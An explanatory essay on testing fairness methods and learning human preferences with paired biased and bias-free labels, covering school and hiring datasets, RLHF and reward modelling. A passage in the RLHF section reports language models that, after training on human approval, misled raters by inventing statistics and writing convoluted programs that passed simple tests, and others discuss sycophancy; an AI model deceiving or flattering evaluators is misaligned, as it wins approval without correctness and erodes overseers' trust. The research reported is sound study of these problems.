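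Suppose the system copies the judges' predictions, except that it changes 80 of those for group B from fail to pass. The judges predicted that 250 students in group B would fail, but 90 of them passed. If the system picks its 80 at random from the 250, about 29 of the changes will be correct and 51 wrong, whereas all 80 will be correct if it picks only from the 90 who passed.

| System | Score on judges' predictions | Score on exam results | Gap in predicted pass rates |
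|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judges | 100% | 78% | 16 points |
| Raises 80 of B's students at random | 92% | 76% | 0 |
| Raises 80 of B's students who passed | 92% | 86% | 0 |
| Gets every exam result right | 78% | 100% | 0 |

The 76% system and the 86% system both changed 80 of group B's predicted fails to passes, so comparing their outputs with the judges' predictions can't distinguish them. Only the exam results show which system changed the predictions for the right students.

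### When the trade-off disappears

In 2019, Michael Wick and colleagues used simulated data to show that fairness and accuracy can rise together when researchers measure both on unbiased labels. Marco Favier and colleagues explained the result mathematically in 2023. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) summarises this work and adopts Favier's framework. In this framework, a hypothetical fair world satisfies the chosen fairness criterion, and a biasing process distorts that world into the data we observe. In the fair world, a perfectly accurate system is also perfectly fair, so the two goals don't conflict.

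This depends on the bias-free labels satisfying the criterion. Suppose 300 of group A's 500 students pass the exam, and 250 of group B's 500. A system that gets everyone right then predicts a pass for 60% of A and 50% of B, which violates demographic parity. Equalising the rates takes at least 50 wrong predictions, which limits accuracy to 95% even on perfect labels. A criterion that compares error rates between groups avoids this problem, because a system that makes no errors satisfies it whatever the pass rates are.

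Even if every label is correct, the people in the data must represent the population. Suppose 100 of group B's 200 failing students dropped out and left no record. Group B's pass rate in the data would be 300 out of 400, or 75%, compared with 60% for group A. A perfectly accurate system would appear to favour group B, and equalising the rates would introduce a bias.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theory guarantees only that the best possible system is both fair and accurate. An intervention that produces a worse system can still equalise the pass rates but lose accuracy, like the 76% system in the table. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given intervention does this.

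### Building SchoolPerformance

Until recently, such experiments had to use simulated labels. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders, 2023) introduced a more realistic dataset, which later studies call SchoolPerformance. It combines the real exam results of 856 high school students, half of them girls, with predictions that other people made about them.

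Lenders and Calders, in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, treat the exam results as fair because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had the chance to show what they could do. The pass rates were also similar, at 84% for girls and 81% for boys.

Lenders (2024, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*) expected people to underrate boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazy and immature at school. In a pilot study, participants predicted grades for eight student profiles, and some saw the same profiles with the sex swapped. For some profiles, participants predicted lower grades when the student was a boy.

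In the main study, each participant saw eight students, each described by a name that indicated their sex and eight facts, such as how long they studied and how much they drank. Participants ranked the students and predicted each one's grade on a scale from 0 to 20, where 10 is a pass. One group went straight to this task. The others first saw material meant to prime them against boys. This was either three example students (boys with grades of 5 and 10 and a girl with 17) or a graph suggesting that risk factors such as absences hurt boys more than girls.

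The simpler way to turn these answers into pass or fail labels is to count a predicted grade of 10 or more as a pass. For the experiments, Lenders instead used the rankings, changing the label to a fail for the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight and to a pass for the two highest. The middle four apparently keep their real exam results, in which case half of the "biased" labels contain no human judgment.

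| Students labelled as passing | Using predicted grades | Using rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who passed | 319 of 361 (88%) | 307 of 361 (85%) |
| Boys who passed | 267 of 346 (77%) | 241 of 346 (70%) |
| Girls who failed | 56 of 67 (84%) | 17 of 67 (25%) |
| Boys who failed | 44 of 82 (54%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

Both versions favour girls who passed and girls who failed. Participants' predicted grades put only 74% of students on the correct side of the pass mark, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been right for 83%.

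Some of the bias against boys came from assumptions about habits such as heavy drinking. Among heavy drinkers, the ranking labels wrongly failed 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys, but the assumption that drinkers fail affected more boys because the group contained 148 boys and only 43 girls. Removing the student's sex from the data would not remove this part of the bias, because a system could still learn to mark down heavy drinkers.

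### Three tests on the same students

Lenders tested four interventions by training models on the ranking labels and scoring them against the exam results. One, massaging, changes borderline training labels until both groups have the same share of passes. Another, situation testing, identifies students whose label differs from those of similar students in the other group. The other two, exponentiated gradient reduction and meta-fair learning, build a fairness requirement into the training. Lenders ran all but meta-fair learning with three types of classifier.

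Massaging and the reduction method made the pass rates more equal and looked effective on the biased labels, but Lenders reports that they lowered accuracy on the exam results, and calls this window dressing. The loss of accuracy is uncertain, because Lenders also describes the system without any intervention as the least accurate. Situation testing did well when combined with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Meta-fair learning was acceptably accurate but left a fairly large gap between boys and girls.

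Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) built *ABCFair*, a benchmark that compares ten fairness methods under the same conditions. They ran it on SchoolPerformance with several settings for how strongly each method enforces fairness, and averaged the results over five random seeds, each with a different split of students into training and test sets. They measured unfairness as the largest relative distance between a group's rate and the overall rate. In the school example, the judges' predicted pass rates are 66% and 50% for the two groups and 58% overall, so their unfairness would be 8/58, or 0.14.

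When tested against the biased labels, the methods showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but when tested against the exam results, their accuracy rose as fairness improved. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results, so a developer who chose a method by its results on the biased labels, as is usual, would have tended to choose a poor one.

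The two studies seem to disagree about whether fairness raises accuracy on the exam results, but both outcomes are possible with these data. The ranking labels pass 324 girls and 248 boys. Raising 76 boys to a pass would equalise the numbers, as would lowering 76 girls to a fail, or raising 38 boys and lowering 38 girls. The table shows the expected results if these students are picked at random.

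| Change to the ranking labels | Match with ranking labels | Match with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
| Raise 76 boys | 91% | 80% |
| Lower 76 girls | 91% | 71% |
| Raise 38 boys and lower 38 girls | 91% | 75% |
| Give everyone a pass | 67% | 83% |

Most of the boys labelled as failing had passed, so changing boys from fail to pass improves accuracy even if they are chosen at random. Nearly all the girls labelled as passing had also passed, so changing girls from pass to fail lowers accuracy considerably. Massaging does both, which may explain the loss of accuracy that Lenders reports. Methods that mainly add passes would gain accuracy, as in ABCFair. Because so many students passed, studies that use this dataset should always report the accuracy of giving everyone a pass, which is 83%. A score no higher than that isn't evidence that an intervention can identify which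 students were misjudged.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bias arose and has the system correct for it, instead of requiring equal outcomes. A neural network estimates each student's real chance of passing. A short program in ProbLog, a language for rules that hold with some probability, converts this estimate into the chance that a biased person would predict a pass. Training compares the converted estimate with the biased labels. For new students, the system skips the conversion and uses the network's own estimate.

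The school example shows how this works. The judges predict a pass for 70% of group B's passing students and 20% of its failing ones. If the network gives a student in group B a 60% chance of passing, the program converts this to

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

This equals the judges' pass rate for group B. The network can therefore match the biased labels on average while estimating that 60% of the group will pass. For group A, the same calculation turns 60% into 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which also equals the judges' pass rate.

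The program needs those error rates in advance. The biased labels can't supply them, because a 50% predicted pass rate could also come from unbiased judges and a group in which only half the students pass. For SchoolPerformance, Adriaensen and colleagues estimated the rates from the exam results. Their method then had a higher F1 score (a measure that combines missed passes and false passes) on the exam results than the other interventions they tried, including massaging, and its gap between boys and girls was close to the real one. It still did worse than a network trained directly on the exam results. When they scored the methods against the biased labels instead, the weaker methods appeared better.

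This comparison favours ProbLog4Fairness, because the method used information from the exam results that the other interventions didn't have. An institution would need some bias-free labels to do the same. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that estimating one error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 184 cases. SchoolPerformance has only 67 girls and 82 boys who failed, so the same formula guarantees estimates only to within about 17 points for girls and 15 for boys. These small samples may be why a simpler program, which assumed that nobody wrongly receives a pass, did better than the full one. In tests on synthetic data, small errors in the rates did little harm.

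### How far to trust one school dataset

These three studies used the same students, so they don't confirm each other as studies of different populations would. Running more random seeds doesn't fix this, because each seed reshuffles the same 856 students. An accuracy of 80% on 856 students has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The dataset also has only one prediction per student, so researchers can't separate noise in a student's prediction from a bias that other students share.

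The researchers induced part of the bias by priming some participants against boys. They recruited participants through social media and websites where people fill in each other's surveys, and no prediction affected a real student. The gap between boys and girls is therefore poor evidence of how teachers judge their pupils. This is less of a problem for testing interventions, where a realistic pattern of bias matters more than a realistic size. Bias that depends on a combination of sex, drinking and study time is more realistic than a penalty applied to boys at random.

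The exam results may also be biased. If unfair marking of boys accounts for the whole 3.5-point difference in pass rates, about 15 boys have the wrong label, which could change a method's accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Even accurate results can reflect unequal preparation, since some students have private tutors or more help at home. Lenders warns against using the dataset to test whether an intervention makes up for such inequalities.

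It is also debatable whether the pass rates are equal enough. Legast and colleagues used 649 of the student records from the same source, in which boys' pass rate was 5.7 points lower than girls'. They considered this gap too large for their assumption that a fair world would have equal pass rates, so they removed some of the passing girls before comparing the interventions.

### Adding bias to existing labels

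Dual-label datasets are rare, so researchers often make their own by taking an ordinary dataset, treating its labels as correct and adding errors to the copy they use for training. They then know which labels are wrong and why, and can vary the amount of bias.

Legast and colleagues did this with school results and with records from two online university courses. For label bias, they lowered the scores of one group and then applied the usual pass mark:

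biased score = true score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise

The penalty β applies only to the disadvantaged group, here boys. On an exam marked from 0 to 20, a β of 0.2 takes 2 points off each boy's grade, so before noise is added, a boy with 11 drops to 9 and fails. The study tested eight interventions at increasing levels of bias and scored each on both the biased and the original labels.

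In the science course, which had 7,040 students, massaging and removing the gender column both looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. Two versions of reject option classification did the reverse. This method changes only the predictions the system is least sure of, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. The pattern matches ABCFair's finding, though the students and most of the methods were different. Several interventions improved both fairness and accuracy on the original labels.

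The best intervention depended on the type of bias. When the labels were correct but some people were missing from the data, massaging did harm, because it changed correct labels to make an unrepresentative sample look equal. Reweighing, which leaves the labels alone and gives some cases more influence on the training, worked much better in those tests. Someone choosing an intervention therefore needs to know how the data became biased, which they can't learn from a score on the biased test set.

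Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used a simpler procedure on seven datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's training labels from favourable to unfavourable, then tested on labels they hadn't changed. The table shows the gap in true-positive rates between the groups in four of their tests. The last column shows how well the other features reveal a person's group, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect identification.

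| Prediction task | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | All flipped | How well features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Flipping labels did much more harm where the features reveal the group. A model that can tell from an X-ray whether the patient is a woman can learn to miss disease in women only. If the model can't tell the groups apart, the flipped labels make its predictions worse for both. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true-positive rate fell as well, so the small gap between the groups doesn't mean the biased labels were harmless.

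Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data usually made little difference to fairness. With 20% of the group's favourable labels flipped, leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. If an institution can get only a few hundred carefully checked labels for a disadvantaged group, this is a reason to use them for testing before adding more doubtful labels to the training data.

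Artificial bias has two weaknesses as a substitute for human responses. First, the original labels may already contain errors. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they added no bias to them. Second, the added errors are simpler than human ones and, like other planted errors, may suit the method under test. Methods that pass such a test still need to be tested on labels from people.

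### Hiring experiments as test data

Audit studies of hiring apply the matched-items method to real employers. Researchers send out comparable applications from fictitious people, assign a characteristic such as age at random, and record who gets an interview.

*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, used a study of this kind in which the economists Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants (around 30) and 14% of the older ones (around 50 or 65).

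The callbacks are the human responses. There are no bias-free labels, so the researchers estimated them in three steps.

1. Train a model to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group.
2. For each applicant, compare the predicted chance of a callback as a younger person with the chance as an older person. The difference is the estimated effect of age.
3. Change some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, guided by the estimated effects, until both groups have the same callback rate.

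They used these repaired labels to test a common intervention, which randomly deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. The table gives the difference in false-positive rates for a random forest classifier. A positive number means that, among applicants whose label was a rejection, the system was more likely to call back younger ones than older ones.

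| Training data | Test labels | Younger minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

Measured against the original labels, the intervention seemed to overcorrect slightly and favour older applicants. Measured against the repaired labels, the same system still favoured younger ones, and with a neural network the gap was 9.5 points. The results differ because the original labels count a younger applicant's undeserved callback as correct. If the system also calls that person back, the error shows up only after the repair. Doubling the discrimination in the data more than doubled the difference between the two measurements.

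The repaired labels are much weaker than exam results, because an audit study shows how much discrimination occurred overall but not which rejections it caused. The printed algorithm also seems to contradict its aim of correcting the decisions in which age mattered most, since it gives callbacks to the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated age effect. The good result for training on repaired labels is partly circular, because the same procedure produced both the training and test labels. The finding that the original labels hide discrimination is more secure, since it follows from the unequal callback rates for comparable résumés, but exactly how much they hide depends on the repair.

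An audit study is still the best of these substitutes for an employer measuring discrimination in its own hiring, while artificial bias is better for learning which kinds of error an intervention can correct. Neither can show whether a system picks people who do the job well. Because fictitious applicants never start work, the employer would have to hire real ones, including some it would normally reject, and track how well they perform.

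## Learning what people want from biased human feedback

Chatbot developers can't look up which of two replies to a request for travel advice is better, the way a school can look up who passed an exam. They therefore show people pairs of replies, ask which one they prefer, and train the chatbot to give replies like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to prefer a confident wrong reply to a hesitant right one, the training rewards confident mistakes.

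### From comparisons to scores

One large source of comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". People can't judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers use comparisons like these to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then adjust the chatbot so its answers score higher.

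The reward model relies on a formula that links scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

probability of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_a − r_b)))

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably people choose the answer with the higher score. If answer a scores 1 point higher than answer b, people prefer a 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0, they choose at random. Training infers scores from people's choices, so if 73% of people prefer a and developers assume β = 1, the reward model learns to score a about 1 point higher than b.

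Only the product of β and the score difference affects the prediction. A β of 2 with a difference of half a point also gives 73%, so the votes alone don't determine β. Developers usually treat it as a constant, and Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the common version of the formula that omits it. They also note that a vote combines judgments about correctness, safety, politeness and much else into one signal, so a reward model may learn to favour longer or politer answers.

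A low β allows for noise but not for bias, because any positive β implies that more than half of people will choose the better answer. If 73% of people prefer "10 cents" to "5 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, the reward model will rank the wrong answer higher, as a majority vote would.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

Even a clever system may be unable to work out people's biases from their choices and correct for them, because different combinations of preferences and biases can explain the same choices. For example, a student might start a paper a month early, expect it to take two weeks, work through several nights and still miss the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, or may enjoy writing at night and not care about deadlines.

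Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

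Their most striking example uses an opposite planner, −p, which does whatever p would do if the rewards were reversed. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this planner the reversed rewards and the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who wants to win and always picks the best move for winning makes the same moves as a perfectly anti-rational player who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing. We can't tell them apart by watching more games, but an assistant that mistook the first player for the second would help them lose when they wanted to win. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of β and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

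When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward R. This rules out needlessly complex explanations, such as a person whose goals change with the day of the week. But it can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), since adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program.

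Preferring simple explanations may even lead to bad ones. One of the simplest is that people are perfectly rational and want to do whatever they do, so anyone who answers 10 cents wanted to give that answer. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic account needs a longer program. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the correct explanation has the shortest program.

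People infer each other's wishes every day, often successfully. According to the paper, they can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, which nobody could have learned from observed behaviour alone. Asking people about their own biases doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because their answers vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

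### Learning a bias from tasks with known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two possibilities for how much has to be assumed. They used simulated mazes in which some squares carried rewards and others penalties. A program called the demonstrator, which came in 12 kinds, moved through each maze. Some kinds were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some over- or underestimated their chances of avoiding slips. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with some randomness.

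When some rewards were known, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples to predict the demonstrator's moves from the maze and its rewards. The network learned how the demonstrator planned, including the demonstrator's biases. The researchers then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the moves in 1,000 other mazes.

Their other method used no known rewards but assumed the demonstrator was close to rational. The network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational agent. The researchers then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together until the network's moves matched the demonstrator's.

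They scored each method by planning the best route for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the true reward that route collected.

| Method | Share of the possible reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume it is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rational | 86.4% |
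| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the identification problem in practice, where a model can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want. Without the near-rational start, the method recovered almost none of the reward, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. For a rational demonstrator in mazes with new walls, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 62% for the method that used known rewards.

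Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. For a rational demonstrator, it recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and suggest combining data with what is already known about human biases. All the demonstrators were programs, and neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the identification problem is a more lasting finding than the size of this loss.

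Known rewards help because they let us reject the anti-rational explanation. If we know that a chess player was trying to win 100 particular games, we know that the player wasn't trying to lose and choosing the wrong moves for that goal, so we can measure the player's mistakes. To apply the result to other games, we have to assume that the player thinks in the same way in them. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

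If respondents were trying to answer correctly, an item with a bias-free label is a task with a known reward. Even a modest number of such items can determine which way people err. This is the strongest theoretical reason to have both a human response and a bias-free label for at least some items.

Suppose raters are asked to pick the more accurate of two answers. On pairs that experts have found equally accurate, raters pick the longer answer 73% of the time instead of 50%. At β = 1, this means length adds 1 point to the longer answer's apparent score. On a new pair without labels, 62% of raters pick the longer answer, which implies a lead of half a point. Subtracting the 1 point for length leaves the shorter answer half a point ahead, so unbiased raters would prefer it 62% of the time. This correction is valid only if length sways raters as much on the new pair as on the labelled ones.

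A known bias can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn which one they prefer.

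### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge reads the question and both answers, and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

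The threshold θ sets the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 got only 0.05, which almost removed it from training.

How much a method trusts a comparison should depend on whether the chosen answer looks biased, rather than on whether the question invites bias. A comparison is especially useful when the person resisted a tempting mistake, and a method that distrusted every answer to a tricky question would discard it. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

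Horter and colleagues used two datasets. One, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Its makers worked with a psychologist and a medical data expert. Each question has a correct answer, and Horter and colleagues asked a language model to pick the wrong option that best matched the bias.

The other dataset, by Simon Malberg and colleagues, contains 30,000 matched items covering 30 biases, and Itzhak and colleagues also drew on it. *CogBias*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses part of it in its own benchmark and explains that the answers lie on an 11-option scale. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias. For each remaining case, they treated the least biased option as correct and the most biased as the human error. "Correct" here often means only that the cue did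 not affect the answer.

To imitate biased raters, each question had three comparisons that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer is favoured three to one. If the judge assigns a β of 0.05 to the biased choices and 0.95 to the correct one, the single correct comparison starts with about six times the influence of the other three combined.

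They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and tested the language model on new questions with two possible answers.

| Training | Correct on the Malberg set | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Biased comparisons, β fixed at 1 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Biased comparisons, β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

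With a fixed β, the model learned the simulated raters' mistakes almost perfectly. Varying β prevented this on both datasets. The Malberg result is reliable because it comes from 2,900 test questions. On BRU, 49.2% is no better than choosing between the two answers at random, and with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the original model could be due to chance.

The method depended heavily on the judge. On the Malberg set, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four biases on which the judge was close to guessing. Every question had the same three-to-one mix, so the comparisons alone couldn't show which answer was right, and all of the improvement had to come from the judge. The study doesn't compare the method with simply training on the judge's verdicts,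 which might have worked just as well.

Horter and colleagues also used bias-free labels, because for some biases the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. They used 20 labelled examples of each of the 29 biases, 580 in total, to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. The labels showed which direction was the error, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be determined from behaviour alone.

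The experiment used simulated raters, not people. The researchers constructed the biased answers and fixed how often the raters chose them, so the experiment has the same weakness as other studies with scripted respondents. Real raters might avoid an obviously biased option, or make mistakes that don't match any textbook bias. They might also have good reasons for a choice that looks biased. For example, someone who wants to continue a failing project may be protecting a reputation for keeping promises, but a judge looking for the sunk cost fallacy would discount that vote. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

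Researchers could start testing this with a small study on BRU. Thirty people comparing the two answers to each of its 205 questions would provide 6,150 real choices, each with a known right answer. Researchers could then measure how often people prefer the biased answer, and whether the judge can distinguish mistaken votes from sound ones.

### Approval and correctness on the same answers

Other experiments have also asked real people to judge answers known to be right or wrong. The most detailed is an older one, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and people with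 programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The correct labels came from readers without a time limit for the first task and from a full set of software tests for the second.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
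| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest software tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The models got better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or writing convoluted programs that passed the simple tests people tried. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct labels instead, correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. These models are far weaker than today's chatbots and the time limits were tight, so the percentages don't apply to them.

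*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a smaller comparison. People compared 96 pairs of answers and judged the two equally good in 39. In the other 57, they preferred the answer that a language model scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%. Some of the 16 disagreements may be the scoring model's errors. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between 59% and 82%.

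*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations that people had rated. Only 12 of the responses contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most errors. Another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and most of the conversations were about topics like recipes, feelings or politics, for which an answer key would be hard to write.

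*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people act on wrong advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. In the fifth, the assistant could argue for either, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded the participant.

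| Did participants learn the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants trusted the assistant with the bad record at least as much as the one with the good record. Arguing for the truth gave assistants little advantage, except when participants were already very confident. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually get no feedback either. Showing them the right answer after some items might help them learn which kinds of answer to distrust, although the experiment tested trust in an assistant rather than skill at rating.

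People like being agreed with, which is another reason to expect approval and correctness to diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one language model with different instructions. When a user who was wrong pressured it, the model ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 59.6% without special instructions. But in a study with 200 people, those who talked to the accurate version rated it lower on respect, satisfaction and trust. The ratings came from discussions of policy questions and the accuracy figures from a separate factual test, so participants weren't knowingly choosing false answers. The instructions may also have made the model sound colder.

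Other studies of flattery have no correctness label, so they show only what people like. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering responses 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with a flattering chatbot over a neutral or a challenging one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

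Agreeing with the user is often appropriate, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human comparisons, including Chatbot Arena's, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Penalising every agreeable answer would therefore discard many sound preferences along with the biased ones. To tell them apart, a developer needs a bias-free label for the user's claim as well as the human vote.

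## Modelling human behaviour with the human responses

Chatbot developers want to keep raters' mistakes out of training, but a forecast of what people will do has to include those mistakes. The human responses are therefore what a forecasting model should predict. The bias-free labels are still needed to detect a model that only gives the right answers, which can look like a good model of people because people are right much of the time.

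### Scoring predicted answers

When many people answer each item, researchers often correlate the model's predicted choice rates with the observed ones. The correlation shows whether the model predicts higher rates for items where more people choose an option, but not whether the predictions are on the right scale. If 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose an option on three items and the model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1. The mean squared error would show that the predictions are off, so both measures are worth reporting.

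For questions with several options, a score can compare whole distributions of answers. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three options, and a model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.2. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turn this into a score by comparing the model with an even split over the options:

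score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even split's distance)

The even split is 0.37 away from people's answers, so the model scores 45. A model that puts everything on the most popular option scores only 18. (In practice, they divide by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on a question that divides people evenly.)

Total variation distance treats every wrong option as equally wrong. For numbers and rating scales, the Wasserstein distance also counts how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. If half of people guess 40 and half guess 60, a model that always guesses 50 has a Wasserstein distance of 10 and a model that always guesses 90 has one of 40, although their total variation distances are the same.

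Predicting a population and predicting individuals are different tasks. Suppose 70% of people choose A, the rest choose B, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. A model that always predicts A correctly predicts 70% of individual choices but gets the distribution wrong. A model that predicts A for a random 70% of people matches the distribution but correctly predicts only 58% of individual choices on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Which model is better depends on whether the user needs the distribution, as a pollster does, or individual predictions, as a tutor does.

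Any of these scores is easier to interpret as a share of the noise ceiling. In the earlier example, an R² of 0.35 is about three-quarters of the maximum with seven respondents per item, but less than two-fifths with 100. The ceiling is especially low when each situation occurs only once, as in a long game where every player has a different history. With one response per item, the highest possible correlation in the same example is 0.33. Distance-based scores have a similar ceiling. If 70% of people would choose one of two options and 20 respondents answer, the observed share typically differs from 70% by 8 points, so even a perfect model would score only about 60.

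### Scoring the departures separately

In the school example, a model that gets every exam result right matches 780 of the judges' 1,000 predictions but none of the 220 that departed from the results. It agrees with the judges 78% of the time, yet it cannot predict when they go wrong. Reports therefore need to give the score on departures separately.

| Model of the judges | Matches on the 780 correct predictions | Matches on the 220 departures | All matches | Mean squared error |
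|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the exam result | 780 | 0 | 78% | 0.220 |
| Always gives the opposite | 0 | 220 | 22% | 0.780 |
| Knows the judges' rates for each group and result | 780 | 0 | 78% | 0.164 |
| Spots half the departures, with 50 false alarms | 730 | 110 | 84% | 0.160 |

The model that always gives the opposite answer has a perfect score on departures, so that score can't stand alone either.

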